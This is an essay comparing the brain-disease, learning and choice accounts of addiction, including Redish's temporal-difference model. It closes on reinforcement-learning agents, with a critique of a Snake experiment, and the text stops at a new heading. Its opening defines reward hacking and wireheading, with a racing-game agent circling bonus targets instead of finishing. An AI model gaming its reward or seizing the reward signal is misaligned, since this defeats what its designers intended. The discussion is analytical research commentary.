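# Addiction as Learning or Choice, and What It Suggests About AI Systems That Pursue a Proxy

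## Is addiction a brain disease or a product of learning?

A person with an addiction keeps taking a drug, or keeps returning to an activity such as gambling, despite serious harm and often despite wanting to stop. Medical authorities in the United States mostly regard addiction as a brain disease. The psychologists Marc Lewis and Gene Heyman have written well-known books against that view. Lewis thinks addiction is an unusually deep habit formed by ordinary learning, and Heyman thinks it is ordinary choice that turns out badly. The subject also interests artificial intelligence researchers, because some AI systems learn by pursuing a reward and can pursue it in ways that undermine what their designers wanted it to encourage.

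An experiment on rats connects the two fields. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that sent a brief current through its electrode. When the electrode was in certain regions, some rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, although it brought them no food or water. In machine learning, *reward* is a number, and training makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. It need not involve any pleasure. The number is normally a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal, as a test score is for education. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a program that plays a racing game for points might circle through the same bonus targets and never finish the race. *Wireheading*, a word that recalls the rats' electrodes, means taking control of the reward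 signal or its measurement instead of doing what the designer meant the reward to encourage.

Addiction is a better comparison for AI systems that pursue a proxy if normal learning can produce it when the reward is of the wrong sort. If addiction instead comes from drugs breaking the brain's learning machinery, a system that learns exactly as designed has no counterpart to that damage.

### The brain-disease model

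Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, declared in 1997 that addiction is a brain disease. He gave the argument at more length in *Addiction Is a Brain Disease*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that drug use begins voluntarily, but that repeated use changes the structure and function of the brain. These changes outlast the drug taking and produce the compulsion that he regarded as the essence of addiction. He described drugs as hijacking the circuits that govern motivation, until taking them comes before everything else in the person's life. He thought that an addicted person had crossed a threshold into a different state, though he admitted that nobody had a clear biological marker for it. He did not think the disease excused patients from taking some responsibility for their recovery.

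Volkow, Koob and McLellan (2016) give a much fuller account of the biology in *Neurobiologic Advances from the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, where they describe addiction as a repeating cycle. Nora Volkow later held Leshner's post, and George Koob is a neuroscientist who has worked for decades on withdrawal. All known addictive drugs cause a sharp release of dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps to drive motivation and learning. The user comes to associate that release with the places, people and moods that precede it. After enough repetitions, the dopamine cells stop firing in response to the reward and fire in response to those cues instead, and the cues set off craving. Food and sex act on the same cells, but eating one's fill quiets them, whereas a drug keeps raising dopamine directly however much the person has already had.

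Other changes appear when the drug wears off. Drugs trigger a much smaller dopamine release in addicted people than in newcomers, the opposite of what researchers once expected. The drug therefore brings less euphoria than it used to, everyday pleasures also become less appealing, and the circuits that handle stress become overactive, so the person now takes the drug largely for relief. Weaker signalling in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control, also makes it harder to carry out a sincere decision to stop. Volkow and colleagues estimate that roughly 10 percent of people exposed to addictive drugs develop the most severe form of addiction.

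Addicted people often cannot understand why they keep taking something that no longer pleases them. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, explain this by distinguishing "liking", the pleasure of having a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it, which a cue alone can trigger. In their experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still licked their lips at sugar, a rat's normal sign of pleasure, but would not feed themselves. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting and contributes little to liking. Under their theory of incentive sensitization, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more and more strongly to drug cues, so wanting can increase while liking stays the same or falls. This theory is compatible with the smaller dopamine release that Volkow and colleagues report, because their finding concerns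 the response to the drug itself and sensitization concerns the response to its cues. It also means that Olds and Milner's rats, which worked for electrical current in the 1954 experiment, may not have enjoyed it.

The disease model also had a social purpose. Leshner hoped the public would come to see people with addiction as patients rather than bad people. In the National Institute on Drug Abuse's *What Does It Mean When We Call Addiction a Brain Disorder* (2018), Volkow credits the model with reducing stigma and helping to persuade policymakers that punishment is a poor way to deal with drug problems.

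### Lewis's learning model

Lewis is a developmental neuroscientist who took opioids as a young man and broke into pharmacies to get them. He does not dispute that repeated drug use changes the brain. "We all agree on that," he told the journalist Jenny Valentish in *Why addiction isn't a disease but instead the result of 'deep learning'*. He complains that most other opponents of the disease model have little to say about the brain. In *The Biology of Desire* (2015) and an open-access paper, *Addiction and the Brain* (2017), he offers a different explanation of the same findings.

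The process starts with a strong desire, often for relief. In *Must we throw out the brain with the bathwater*, Snoek quotes a heroin user from the book who says that the drug took away a "misty layer of anxiety". Each repetition changes synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in ways that make the same desire and act more likely next time. Lewis thinks all habits form through this loop and that strong emotion speeds it up.

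Someone who spends the day getting hold of a drug repeatedly processes the sights and thoughts connected with it. The striatum, a region deep in the brain that supports the pursuit of rewards, becomes more sensitive to these cues, which then attract the person more strongly. In Lewis's account, dopamine also draws attention to whatever goal is close at hand and inhibits awareness of others, such as going out on a date. This narrow focus is strengthened by delay discounting, psychologists' term for people's general tendency to give a reward less weight the further off it is.

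The reward also lasts a few hours at most, so the desire soon returns, now accompanied by loss, shame and sometimes withdrawal. Lewis needs this step to explain why addiction is more destructive than practising the piano, which also changes the brain through repetition.

Prefrontal control weakens later. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is important for reasoning and self-control, works harder than usual in the early stages, perhaps because the person is trying to manage the new experience. Over time it loses its working connection with the striatum, and the brain prunes synapses that it no longer uses. Within the striatum, activity shifts from the lower part, which is prominent in impulsive pursuit, to the upper part, which supports automatic responses to a cue. By now the habit sustains itself. It has merged with older habits of anxiety or low mood, and the person's life has narrowed.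 In a post on his blog, Memoirs of an Addicted Brain, Lewis describes losing close friends, a woman he loved, money and his place at university as an addict, and how other rewards became harder to reach as the pull of the drug grew.

Lewis sums up addiction as "motivated repetition that gives rise to deep learning". By "deep" he means entrenched, and the phrase is unrelated to deep learning in computer science, which means training neural networks with many layers. In a passage that appears in *Addiction and Moralization*, he denies that voluntary choice fuels addictive behaviour, which separates him from Heyman.

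### Whether brain change shows disease

Lewis's main argument against the disease model is that brain changes like those in addiction also follow other kinds of intense, repeated pursuit. If so, finding these changes in addicted people does not by itself show that anything is wrong with their brains.

His strongest support comes from Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, who did much of the work on the shift from the lower to the upper striatum. They see "nothing aberrant or unusual" in habit taking over behaviour this way. The same mechanism lets a person eat, talk and drive at once. This is a significant concession because the disease model relies on their findings, but it leaves open whether drugs push the mechanism further than anything else does.

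According to reviews, brain activity in gambling and binge eating is nearly identical to that in drug addiction, and Lewis counts this among the strongest evidence against the disease view. It weakens the claim that drugs cause the brain changes. But a defender can define the disease more broadly to include these conditions, and Volkow and colleagues already treat pathological gambling as a related disorder of self-regulation.

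Lovers also think obsessively about one person and discount the consequences, and in prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, dopamine release in the lower striatum helps to create the bond. "If addiction is a disease, then so apparently is love," Lewis writes. The studies support a shared mechanism but provide much less evidence about its strength. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, in *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease*, knew of no scanning study that directly compared addicted people's dopamine response to drug cues with their response to other cues that matter to them, and none that compared it with non-users' response to meaningful cues of their own. Without such measurements, Lewis can claim that the changes are similar in kind but can only guess that they are similar in degree.

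Lewis also uses recovery to support his view. Connolly and colleagues found that grey matter in parts of the prefrontal cortex had returned to normal in people with six months to a year of abstinence, and was above normal in people who had abstained for longer. Lewis takes this to mean that grey matter changes in response to experience. But the study compared different people at different stages, so those with more grey matter may have been more likely to stay off drugs. Recovery also does not rule out disease. Lewis himself notes that people recover from strokes through the same plasticity, and a stroke is a medical condition. Snoek, who interviews people with addictions, finds the book hopeful, perhaps too hopeful. She asks about the chronic cases, and many of the people she meets have lost things they will not get back.

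In her essay for the National Institute on Drug Abuse, Volkow responds to the learning argument by calling learning fundamental to the disease model. She writes that drugs do their harm because they engage the same learning processes as natural rewards, and she lists "a learned behavior" among the things addiction is. She thinks a learning account misses biological variation, since most people who try drugs never become addicted and genes account for part of the difference. This is a weak reason to prefer the word "disease", because people differ in how readily they learn anything. Blithikioti, Fried and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Reevaluating the brain disease model of addiction*, that genetic variation correlates with educational attainment and divorce too.

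### The defence by Heilig and colleagues

Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) defend the brain disease view more carefully in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*. They largely concede that no brain scan can distinguish an addicted person from anyone else, that human imaging studies mostly establish correlation, and that many of the structural findings also appear in other psychiatric disorders. They no longer treat a chronic, relapsing course as essential to addiction, since many people recover, often without treatment.

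They still call addiction a disease, but in a more modest sense. In medicine, they argue, a disease is an agreed label for a cluster of harmful changes in the body's structure or function, and scans are no more necessary for diagnosing addiction than for diagnosing epilepsy, migraine or schizophrenia. Their evidence about causes comes from animal experiments, in which researchers can manipulate the relevant circuits. They also redefine compulsion as a shift in probabilities. Addicted people can choose well much of the time, but they make choices that harm them more often than they otherwise would, sometimes with fatal results.

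Heilig and colleagues then ask what is probably the right question: does addictive behaviour mostly come from healthy brains responding normally to their circumstances, or from faulty circuits that make harmful choices more likely? They answer it less well, observing that all choices originate in the brain and that the disease view "simply states that neurobiology is an undeniable component of addiction". Blithikioti and colleagues reply that nobody disagrees with this, and that the same reasoning would count too many things as brain diseases. Divorce, for example, can make people depressed, presumably through its effects on their brains, but it is not a brain disease. A stronger and more substantive claim would be that addiction resembles Alzheimer's disease, in which a brain fault comes first and produces the symptoms, but Blithikioti and colleagues find little evidence for this.

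The 2021 paper also argues that the disease view is justified because it is beneficial. Pickard objects that only evidence can justify a scientific theory, and that the benefits are uncertain. In the studies she reviews, biological labels for mental disorders reduce blame and raise public support for treatment, but they also make people with those disorders seem more dangerous and unpredictable. In one experiment, people with mild to moderate alcohol problems who were given the disease account felt less able to change than those given a psychosocial one. Blithikioti and colleagues add that many approved medicines for nicotine, alcohol and opioid addiction predate the neuroscience behind the disease model. The medicines still work. Heilig and colleagues rank treatment for opioid addiction among the most beneficial in clinical medicine, and patients can take it without accepting any theory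 of addiction.

### Learned and diseased

Calling a condition learned describes how it arose, while calling it a disease claims that something in the body no longer works as it should, so a condition could be both. Robert Kass and Loreta Matheo made this point in a 2019 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where Lewis had restated his case the year before. They called his opposition between learning and disease a false dichotomy, arguing that autoimmune diseases also take over normal physiology and are still diseases. Lewis replied that the argument "seems reasonable and bears further reflection". He had already conceded in *Addiction and the Brain* that the boundary between pathology and learning is "not a line but a zone", and that some of the changes in addiction might count as both.

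Lewis's remaining objection is largely to the disease model's effect on treatment. He thinks patients treated under it have to confess that they are incapable and submit to a regime from outside, when recovery depends on their forming new goals. Rastegar, a physician at Johns Hopkins, thought this attitude dangerous during an opioid epidemic, because medication works much better than anything else for opioid addiction. Lewis answered that opioids cause chemical dependence as well as a habit, and he agreed that medication should come first, to reduce the risk of overdose. The practical disagreement about these patients is therefore fairly small. *Fifty years at the addiction bench and bedside* (2026) attempts a middle position. It describes addiction as an "acquired adaptive brain state", neither healthy nor chosen, and recovery as new learning in which cues lose their predictive strength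 and other rewards become attractive again.

Learning can also harm an animal that has no disease. Pickard borrows a parable from the philosopher Jerome Wakefield in which a newly hatched gosling sees a fox first, imprints on it and follows it until the fox eats the gosling. The gosling's nervous system worked normally, but evolution had not prepared it for that input. Some researchers similarly explain addiction as a mismatch between brains that evolved among weak plant drugs and a world of pure heroin and hypodermic needles.

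Pickard guesses that addiction is a brain disease in some people and not in others. Advanced alcohol addiction is a good candidate because heavy drinking can destroy a lot of grey matter, although researchers would still have to show that the damage causes the drinking. Gambling is a poor candidate because a slot machine puts no chemical into the brain, and its designers rely on an ordinary feature of learning, the tendency to keep responding when rewards arrive unpredictably.

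## Is addiction a choice?

Heyman agrees with Lewis that addiction is not a disease, but he starts from what addicted people do rather than what happens in their brains. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he argues that they take drugs voluntarily, by the same rules that govern everyone's daily decisions. Nobody chooses to become addicted, but people choose to take a drug on one occasion and then another, and the result can be a way of life they would never have picked.

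Heyman (2017) defines "voluntary" in a way that researchers can test. Behaviour is voluntary to the extent that its consequences control it, and involuntary to the extent that a preceding stimulus triggers it. People wink when they expect to gain something by it, whereas a puff of air makes them blink regardless of the consequences. The difference is one of degree. Some people with Tourette's syndrome stop ticcing while they perform surgery or fly a plane, but Heyman still classes tics as involuntary because it takes extraordinary conditions to suppress them. He claims that ordinary consequences are enough to change drug use in people with addictions.

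*Quitting Drugs* (Heyman, 2013) collects historical cases in which drug use fell after a new law or a higher price. After the Harrison Act made non-medical use of opiates and cocaine illegal in the United States in 1914, middle-class users of laudanum, an opium preparation, largely gave it up and did not switch to heroin, though many young heroin users carried on. When Prohibition pushed up the price of alcohol in Canada, cases of cirrhosis, a liver disease that mostly affects heavy drinkers, fell by about a third. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, but they suggest that laws and prices can reduce addiction, whereas nobody expects them to reduce schizophrenia.

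Contingency management is a more direct test. Clinics that use it give patients money, vouchers or small prizes for drug-free urine samples. *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017) reports growing evidence that patients abstain more under this method than with counselling or cognitive-behavioural therapy. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes an early example from 1991, in which cocaine users who received cash incentives stayed off the drug longer than those in a 12-step programme. The incentive group also received education about drugs, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the money.

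In *An Emergent Consequence of Elementary Choice Principles* (2013), Heyman also cites an experiment in which Serge Ahmed's group let rats take large amounts of cocaine for weeks, then offered them a choice between cocaine and saccharin, a sweetener. The rats typically chose saccharin more than 75 percent of the time. When the researchers made saccharin slower or harder to get, the rats chose cocaine more often, but never more than half the time. Heavy exposure had evidently not made cocaine irresistible to most of them. But only a minority of people exposed to addictive drugs become severely addicted, and an average preference could hide a similar minority of rats.

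### How many people quit

Heyman's best-known evidence comes from four surveys of the general US population. Interviewers asked about symptoms of "dependence", psychiatry's term for addiction at the time. A diagnosis required at least three of seven signs, such as tolerance, withdrawal or failed attempts to stop, within a year. Heyman then took the people who had ever met the criteria for an illegal drug and calculated how many had not met them for at least the past year.

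| Survey | Years | People interviewed | In remission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiological Catchment Area survey | 1980–84 | nearly 20,000 | 57% |
| National Comorbidity Survey | 1990–92 | about 8,100 | 76% |
| National Comorbidity Survey Replication | 2001–03 | about 9,200 | 83% |
| National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions | 2001–02 | about 43,000 | 81% |

The first survey has a lower rate partly because its researchers combined dependence with drug abuse, a separate diagnosis, and required former users to have no symptoms at all. In the later surveys, someone with two symptoms could still count as in remission, so remission does not always mean abstinence. The pattern also appears in Canada, where *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible* (2020) reports that 72 percent of people with a history of cannabis dependence in a national sample were in remission.

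The largest American survey also recorded when symptoms began and ended. Half of the people who had been dependent on cocaine were in remission within four years, and half of those dependent on marijuana within six. Since dependence on illegal drugs typically starts at about 20, most of these people had quit by 30. Dependence on legal drugs lasted much longer. It took 16 years for half of the people dependent on alcohol to be in remission, and about 30 years for cigarettes. People quit cocaine sooner than cigarettes even though rats take to cocaine much more readily than to nicotine. Heyman thinks dependence on legal drugs lasts longer because they are easier to get.

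Most people seem to have quit without professional help. In the largest survey, only 16 percent of those who currently met the criteria were in treatment, even counting self-help groups and religious counselling. A National Academies text describes remission without any intervention as the usual outcome of substance use disorders. In interviews, former users say they could not afford both drugs and groceries, were too old to go back to jail, or wanted to be better parents. Single people stay addicted longer than married people, although this could be partly because people who quit find it easier to marry.

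Roughly the same proportion of dependent users quit each year, about 16 percent for cocaine, however long they had been dependent. In *Addiction and Choice*, Heyman (2013) treats this as evidence against the brain-disease model. If drugs steadily reduced the ability to stop, long-term users should quit less often than recent ones. But the rate would also look constant if drugs did most of their damage before a person met the criteria for dependence. Heyman finds the result surprising and says that no theory of addiction predicts it.

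### Objections to the remission evidence

Clinicians see much worse outcomes, with many of their patients relapsing. Heyman answers that people in treatment have more psychiatric disorders than other addicted people, and that early researchers studied them almost exclusively, often in prison hospitals. He cites Lee Robins's study of American soldiers who had become addicted to opiates in Vietnam. Nearly 70 percent of the few who had been in treatment relapsed within a year, compared with less than 12 percent of the others. The worst-affected soldiers were probably the most likely to seek treatment, so the difference does not show that treatment was harmful. The soldiers had also left the place where they used the drug, which most addicted people cannot do.

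The surveys also rely on people's memory and honesty, and they miss some heavy users who have died, gone to prison or avoided the interviewers. Heyman convincingly answers the worry about missing people. He calculates that if the later surveys had missed a quarter as many addicted people as they counted, and none of those missed had quit, the remission rate would fall from 80 to 64 percent. For the rate to fall to 20 percent, the surveys would need to have missed three addicted people for every one they counted, or almost 20 million additional Americans.

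He has less evidence about the accuracy of memory. In a later follow-up of the Vietnam veterans, 6 percent reported recent opiate use and hair tests detected it in 4.5 percent, so the veterans were not hiding their drug use. But this comparison only covers reports about the previous three months, not how accurately people remember the severity of a habit from fifteen years earlier.

Heilig and colleagues argue that even if the figures are right, remission doesn't conflict with addiction being a brain disease, because people recover from many diseases without treatment. Heyman replies that the reasons for recovery are different, since wanting to make one's parents proud can help to end an addiction but not Alzheimer's disease or cancer. This is a good argument against the older claim that addiction is chronic and that drug use becomes involuntary. It is much weaker against the modest version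 that Heilig and colleagues defend, in which faulty circuits only make harmful choices more likely.

### Melioration

If addicted people respond to consequences, Heyman has to explain why they keep using for years while the consequences get worse. His main explanation is *melioration*, which means always choosing the option with the higher immediate value and ignoring how that choice changes the value of later options. He imagines a dinner guest whose family will disown him if he comes home drunk again. The guest keeps accepting brandies because each one, considered alone, seems better than no brandy. He would refuse them all if he compared a whole evening of drinking with a sober one.

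A made-up example shows how the trap works. Let *f* be the share of a person's recent choices that went to the drug, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and suppose that:

- the drug is worth 10 − 7*f*
- the alternative is worth 8 − 6*f*

The drug becomes less valuable with use because of tolerance. The alternative, which might be work or time with family, also loses value because drug use damages it. At any moment the drug is worth 2 − *f* more than the alternative. This is always positive, so a person who compares only the two current values takes the drug every time. The average return per choice is:

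*f*(10 − 7*f*) + (1 − *f*)(8 − 6*f*) = 8 − 4*f* − *f*²

| Share of choices going to the drug | Value of drug | Value of alternative | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Someone who never takes the drug averages 8, and someone who always takes it averages 3, even though the drug is the better option at every choice. Increasing *f* brings a direct gain at a rate of 2 − *f*, but it also reduces the value of both options, which lowers the average at a rate of 6 + *f*. The person notices the gain but overlooks the larger loss.

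Stopping is hard for the same reason. Suppose *f* covers the last ten choices and the person chose the drug all ten times. The first time they abstain, they get 2 instead of 3. The second abstention brings 2.6 and the third 3.2, which is more than the 3 they were getting before. But the drug's value also recovers, and its advantage over the alternative grows from 1 towards 2 as the abstinence continues, so in this example temptation is greatest for someone who has been abstinent for a while.

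Experiments on choice in many species also support melioration. Animals and people tend to divide their choices between two options in proportion to the rewards they get from each, a regularity called the matching law. Melioration would produce this pattern, because someone who keeps moving to the better option stops only when both return the same amount per choice. In 1986 Heyman and the psychologist Richard Herrnstein designed an experiment in which matching would earn the lowest possible rate of reward, and their subjects shifted towards it anyway. Heyman and Dunn later found that current and former heavy drug users were more likely to meliorate than other people. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether short-sighted choosing leads to drug use or drug use leads to short-sighted choosing.

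Heyman thinks drugs are more destructive than most pleasures because they give pleasure immediately and do harm later, do not satisfy the user for long, intoxicate, and reduce the value of competing activities. His model predicts that even a person who considers only the next choice will keep their drug use moderate if the alternative activity becomes more rewarding the more time they spend on it, and if drug use does not make that activity less rewarding.

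### Hyperbolic discounting

Melioration does not explain why people sincerely resolve to abstain and then change their minds when the drug is in front of them. For this Heyman draws on George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies how people value delayed rewards. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, gives the formula for hyperbolic discounting:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *V* is the present value of a reward, *A* is its value if received immediately, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. For example, a person with *k* = 1 per day might choose between 50 units on one day and 100 units three days later. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger one is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward arrives, it is worth 50 and the larger one is worth 100/4, or 25,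 so the person takes the smaller one. The preference switches two days before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth about 16.7.

Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in economics, does not produce this reversal. It assumes that each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. If each day leaves a fraction *r* of the value, then *d* days ahead the smaller reward is worth 50*r*^*d* and the larger one 100*r*^(*d* + 3). The ratio of the first to the second is 1/(2*r*³), which does not depend on *d*. With *r* = 0.9, the larger reward is worth more both ten days ahead (25.4 against 17.4) and at the moment of choice (72.9 against 50). A more impatient person, with *r* = 0.7, would prefer the smaller reward at both times. Such a person might use drugs heavily but would not keep making and breaking resolutions.

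Ainslie thinks people resist temptation by treating each choice as a test of how they will choose in the future. The hyperbolic formula shows why this can work. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up every three days. Someone who decides only about today takes the 50, but someone who adds up the present values of sixteen such choices finds that waiting every time is worth slightly more than taking the 50 every time. The method works only if the person believes that today's choice will set the pattern. An excuse such as "today is special" weakens that belief, and after many broken resolutions an addicted person may not believe any new promise.

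Discounting also helps explain why contingency management can work for people who have not stopped for the sake of their health or their marriage. The harm to either is uncertain and may be years away. A voucher is worth much less, but it arrives soon and reliably.

### Lewis's review of Heyman

In *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"* (2011), a review of Heyman's book, Lewis called the opposition between disease and choice a false dichotomy. In his view, Heyman dismisses neuroscience because Heyman assumes that any biological explanation must make drug use involuntary, when it could instead explain how people come to make such bad choices. Lewis pointed out that an alcoholic can plan a route home that avoids every bar and still end up drinking that evening. He thought Heyman's comparison of short-term and long-term value left out the urgency that makes this happen.

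Lewis attributes that urgency to dopamine. In a brain-scanning study by Risinger and colleagues, users' cocaine craving and reward-circuit activity both peaked just before they took the drug and fell right afterwards. Lewis thinks this sudden rise matches Ainslie's hyperbolic curve, and he criticises Heyman for relying on discounting curves that rise too gradually. Little of this disagreement remains, since Heyman's 2013 papers include hyperbolic discounting among the principles behind addiction.

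Lewis also argues that addictive behaviour is involuntary by Heyman's own definition, because cues drive it more than consequences do. A study at McLean Hospital, which Heyman discusses in later work, may answer this. Heroin users on a locked ward craved the drug most on days when they knew they could have it and least on days when they could not. Heyman infers that they were adjusting their cravings to the consequences, since craving is pleasant when the drug is coming and frustrating when it is not. But the study had only six subjects, and Lewis would expect the same result because knowing that heroin is available is also a cue.

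Lewis's strongest point is that addiction weakens the brain systems for self-control that people need to reflect on their options and imagine the future, which is how Heyman says they quit. Heyman can reply that most people eventually quit anyway. This shows that they keep some capacity to choose, but that capacity could still be damaged. A yearly quit rate of 16 percent among dependent cocaine users would mean that 84 percent don't quit in a given year.

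Lewis concludes that addiction is "neither entirely voluntary nor entirely involuntary", though elsewhere he goes further and denies that voluntary choice fuels it. Clark's *Choosing Irrationality* (2009), a mostly admiring review of Heyman's book, reaches a similar view without relying on dopamine. Clark accepts that drug use is voluntary in Heyman's sense, but thinks it can still be compulsive if the person is almost certain to repeat it until the available rewards change. He says addicted people describe their experience this way too. Heyman's evidence does not contradict Clark, because a person can respond to a change in incentives and still be very unlikely to stop without one.

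## Do AI systems trained by reward become addicted to it?

Training by reward can give an AI system a bad habit, but it is much less clear that it can give the system anything like a craving for reward. The two are easy to confuse because neuroscientists and computer scientists describe learning with the same mathematics. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish took a learning rule from computer science and changed one term to represent a drug, and AI safety researchers later borrowed his model.

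### Redish's model

The rule is called temporal-difference learning. An agent keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much future reward it can expect from each situation. When it moves to a new situation, it compares the outcome with that estimate. The gap is the *reward prediction error*, which Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), writes in essentially this form:

*δ* = *γ*(*R* + *V*′) − *V*

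Here *R* is the reward received, *V*′ is the estimated value of the new situation, and *γ* is a discount for delay. The agent then adds a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate *η*, to its old estimate:

*V* ← *V* + *ηδ*

The agent raises its estimate of the reward when an outcome is better than expected and lowers it when the outcome is worse. Once the agent predicts the reward correctly, the prediction error is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries this error signal, which would explain why dopamine neurons shift from firing at rewards to firing at the cues that predict them.

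Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the dose. Redish represents this with a surge, *D*, that learning cannot cancel:

*δ* = max{*γ*(*R* + *V*′) − *V* + *D*, *D*}

The error can no longer fall below *D*, so every dose raises the estimate, however high it already is. With a learning rate of 0.1 and *D* = 2, each dose adds at least 0.2, and a hundred doses add at least 20. The table compares an ordinary reward of 10 with a drug that gives the same reward plus the surge, ignoring discounting and any later rewards.

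| Times received | Learned value of ordinary reward | Learned value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 206.6 |

The model depends on the drug setting a minimum for the error. If the drug only added 2 to the error each time, the learned value would settle at 12, and the drug would have the same effect as a slightly larger reward.

In Redish's simulations, agents first took the drug because it was rewarding, but the dopamine surge gradually became the main reason. A large enough alternative reward could still draw them away from the drug. Higher costs also reduced their drug use, though only about half as steeply as they reduced the use of natural rewards. Redish suggests that this could explain why vouchers help people with addictions but do not always work. He thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without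 limit. When he made dopamine slightly less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved similarly.

The model falls somewhere between Lewis's account and the brain-disease theorists'. The learning rule is intact, as Lewis would expect, but a chemical gives it a false signal. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) describes such models as compatible with the disease view.

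### Tests of the model

Researchers could test one of Redish's predictions using a phenomenon called blocking. If a light already predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the light and a tone together before the food, an animal learns little about the tone. The animal already expects the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. Redish predicted that the animal would still learn about the tone if the reward were a drug that always produces a positive error.

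Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that blocking still occurred with a drug. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) suspected that the model might apply only to some animals. All their rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. Redish's later review, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), counts this as the result he predicted. It fits the fact that only a minority of drug users become addicted. But the original model attributes the surge to the drug's chemistry and does not explain why the same drug would leave blocking intact in most rats.

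Another experiment contradicts the model more directly. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, even a smaller dose should make the remaining lever more valuable. Redish reports that the results did not fit, and suggests that rats that are not addicted may be trying to keep a steady level of the drug in their bodies. The equation also implies that a painful shock given with the drug would not deter drug use, since the error would still be at least *D*. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) points out that animals ignore punishment only after long exposure to a drug. It offers a different model that does allow for blocking, and in which abstract judgements about drug use can stay accurate while lower-level preferences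 become distorted.

In the most direct test, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025, *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*) recorded from individual dopamine neurons while rats heard one tone that predicted sucrose and another that predicted remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. If each dose keeps adding value, the opioid tone should eventually produce a larger response than the sucrose tone. The 21 neurons responded about equally to both, even though the rats would work harder for the opioid. Compared with rats that had never had opioids, the exposed rats also had stronger responses to the sucrose tone and to a tone that predicted nothing. Opioids had apparently made the dopamine system more reactive in general, which is different from overvaluing one reward. The study used only male rats and one opioid, so it does not show whether the same is true of cocaine.

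The model also fits gambling poorly. As *Disordered gambling* observes, it implies that drugs have a unique power to cause addiction, and a slot machine supplies no surge. Redish and his colleagues proposed a separate mechanism for gambling in 2007. In that model, a win raises the estimated value of a bet, but a loss can lead the agent to classify the situation as a new one, which leaves the old estimate unchanged. A gambler might similarly decide that a loss did not count because it happened at the wrong table. This model is a more useful comparison for AI than the drug model because an artificial learner could make the same mistake without a drug. By 2021 Redish regarded addiction as a symptom that several faults in decision-making could cause.

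### An experiment with a game of Snake

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) describes an early attempt to produce addiction in an artificial agent. The agent played Snake, a game in which a moving snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The agent learned by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The snake started four cells long on an 8 × 8 board. An ordinary seed gave 20 points and made the snake one cell longer.

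The researchers added a second item, the "drug". In the baseline setting it gave no points and caused no growth. In the second setting it gave 30 points and added 4 cells, and in the third it gave 120 points and added 8 cells. The drug gave more points at once but used up more of the board for each point, leaving less room to score later. The researchers trained agents 20 times in each setting, for up to 22,000 iterations.

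The baseline agents scored significantly higher. In both drug settings, the agents settled into mediocre play and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though not significantly so. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may have got stuck on a poor strategy, which more exploration could fix. The baseline comparison is also unfair because bumping into the harmless item did not make the snake longer and the game harder.

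The paper builds on Redish, but its drug is just a large ordinary reward, which the agent can learn to predict exactly. It lacks the surge in Redish's model that learning cannot cancel. Any preference for the drug would have to come from something else, such as the discount of 0.9 per step, which makes a reward ten steps away worth about a third of an immediate one. This discounting is closer to the impatience in Heyman's and Ainslie's accounts than to Redish's model.

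The experiment does not test the paper's mathematics either. Behzadan and colleagues derive a condition that should be sufficient for addiction:

(*k* − 1)/*γ* > *n*² − *L*₀

Here *k* is the drug's reward as a multiple of the seed's, *n* is the width of the board and *L*₀ is the snake's starting length. The paper says the third setting meets this condition. But with *k* = 6 and *γ* = 0.9, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60, and *k* would have to be more than 55 to meet it. A second condition in the paper requires the drug's growth to exceed *k*, so the growth from a single drug would have to fill nearly all of the 60 free cells. The experiment is of historical interest, but it provides almost no evidence that AI systems can become addicted.

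### Whether trained agents pursue reward

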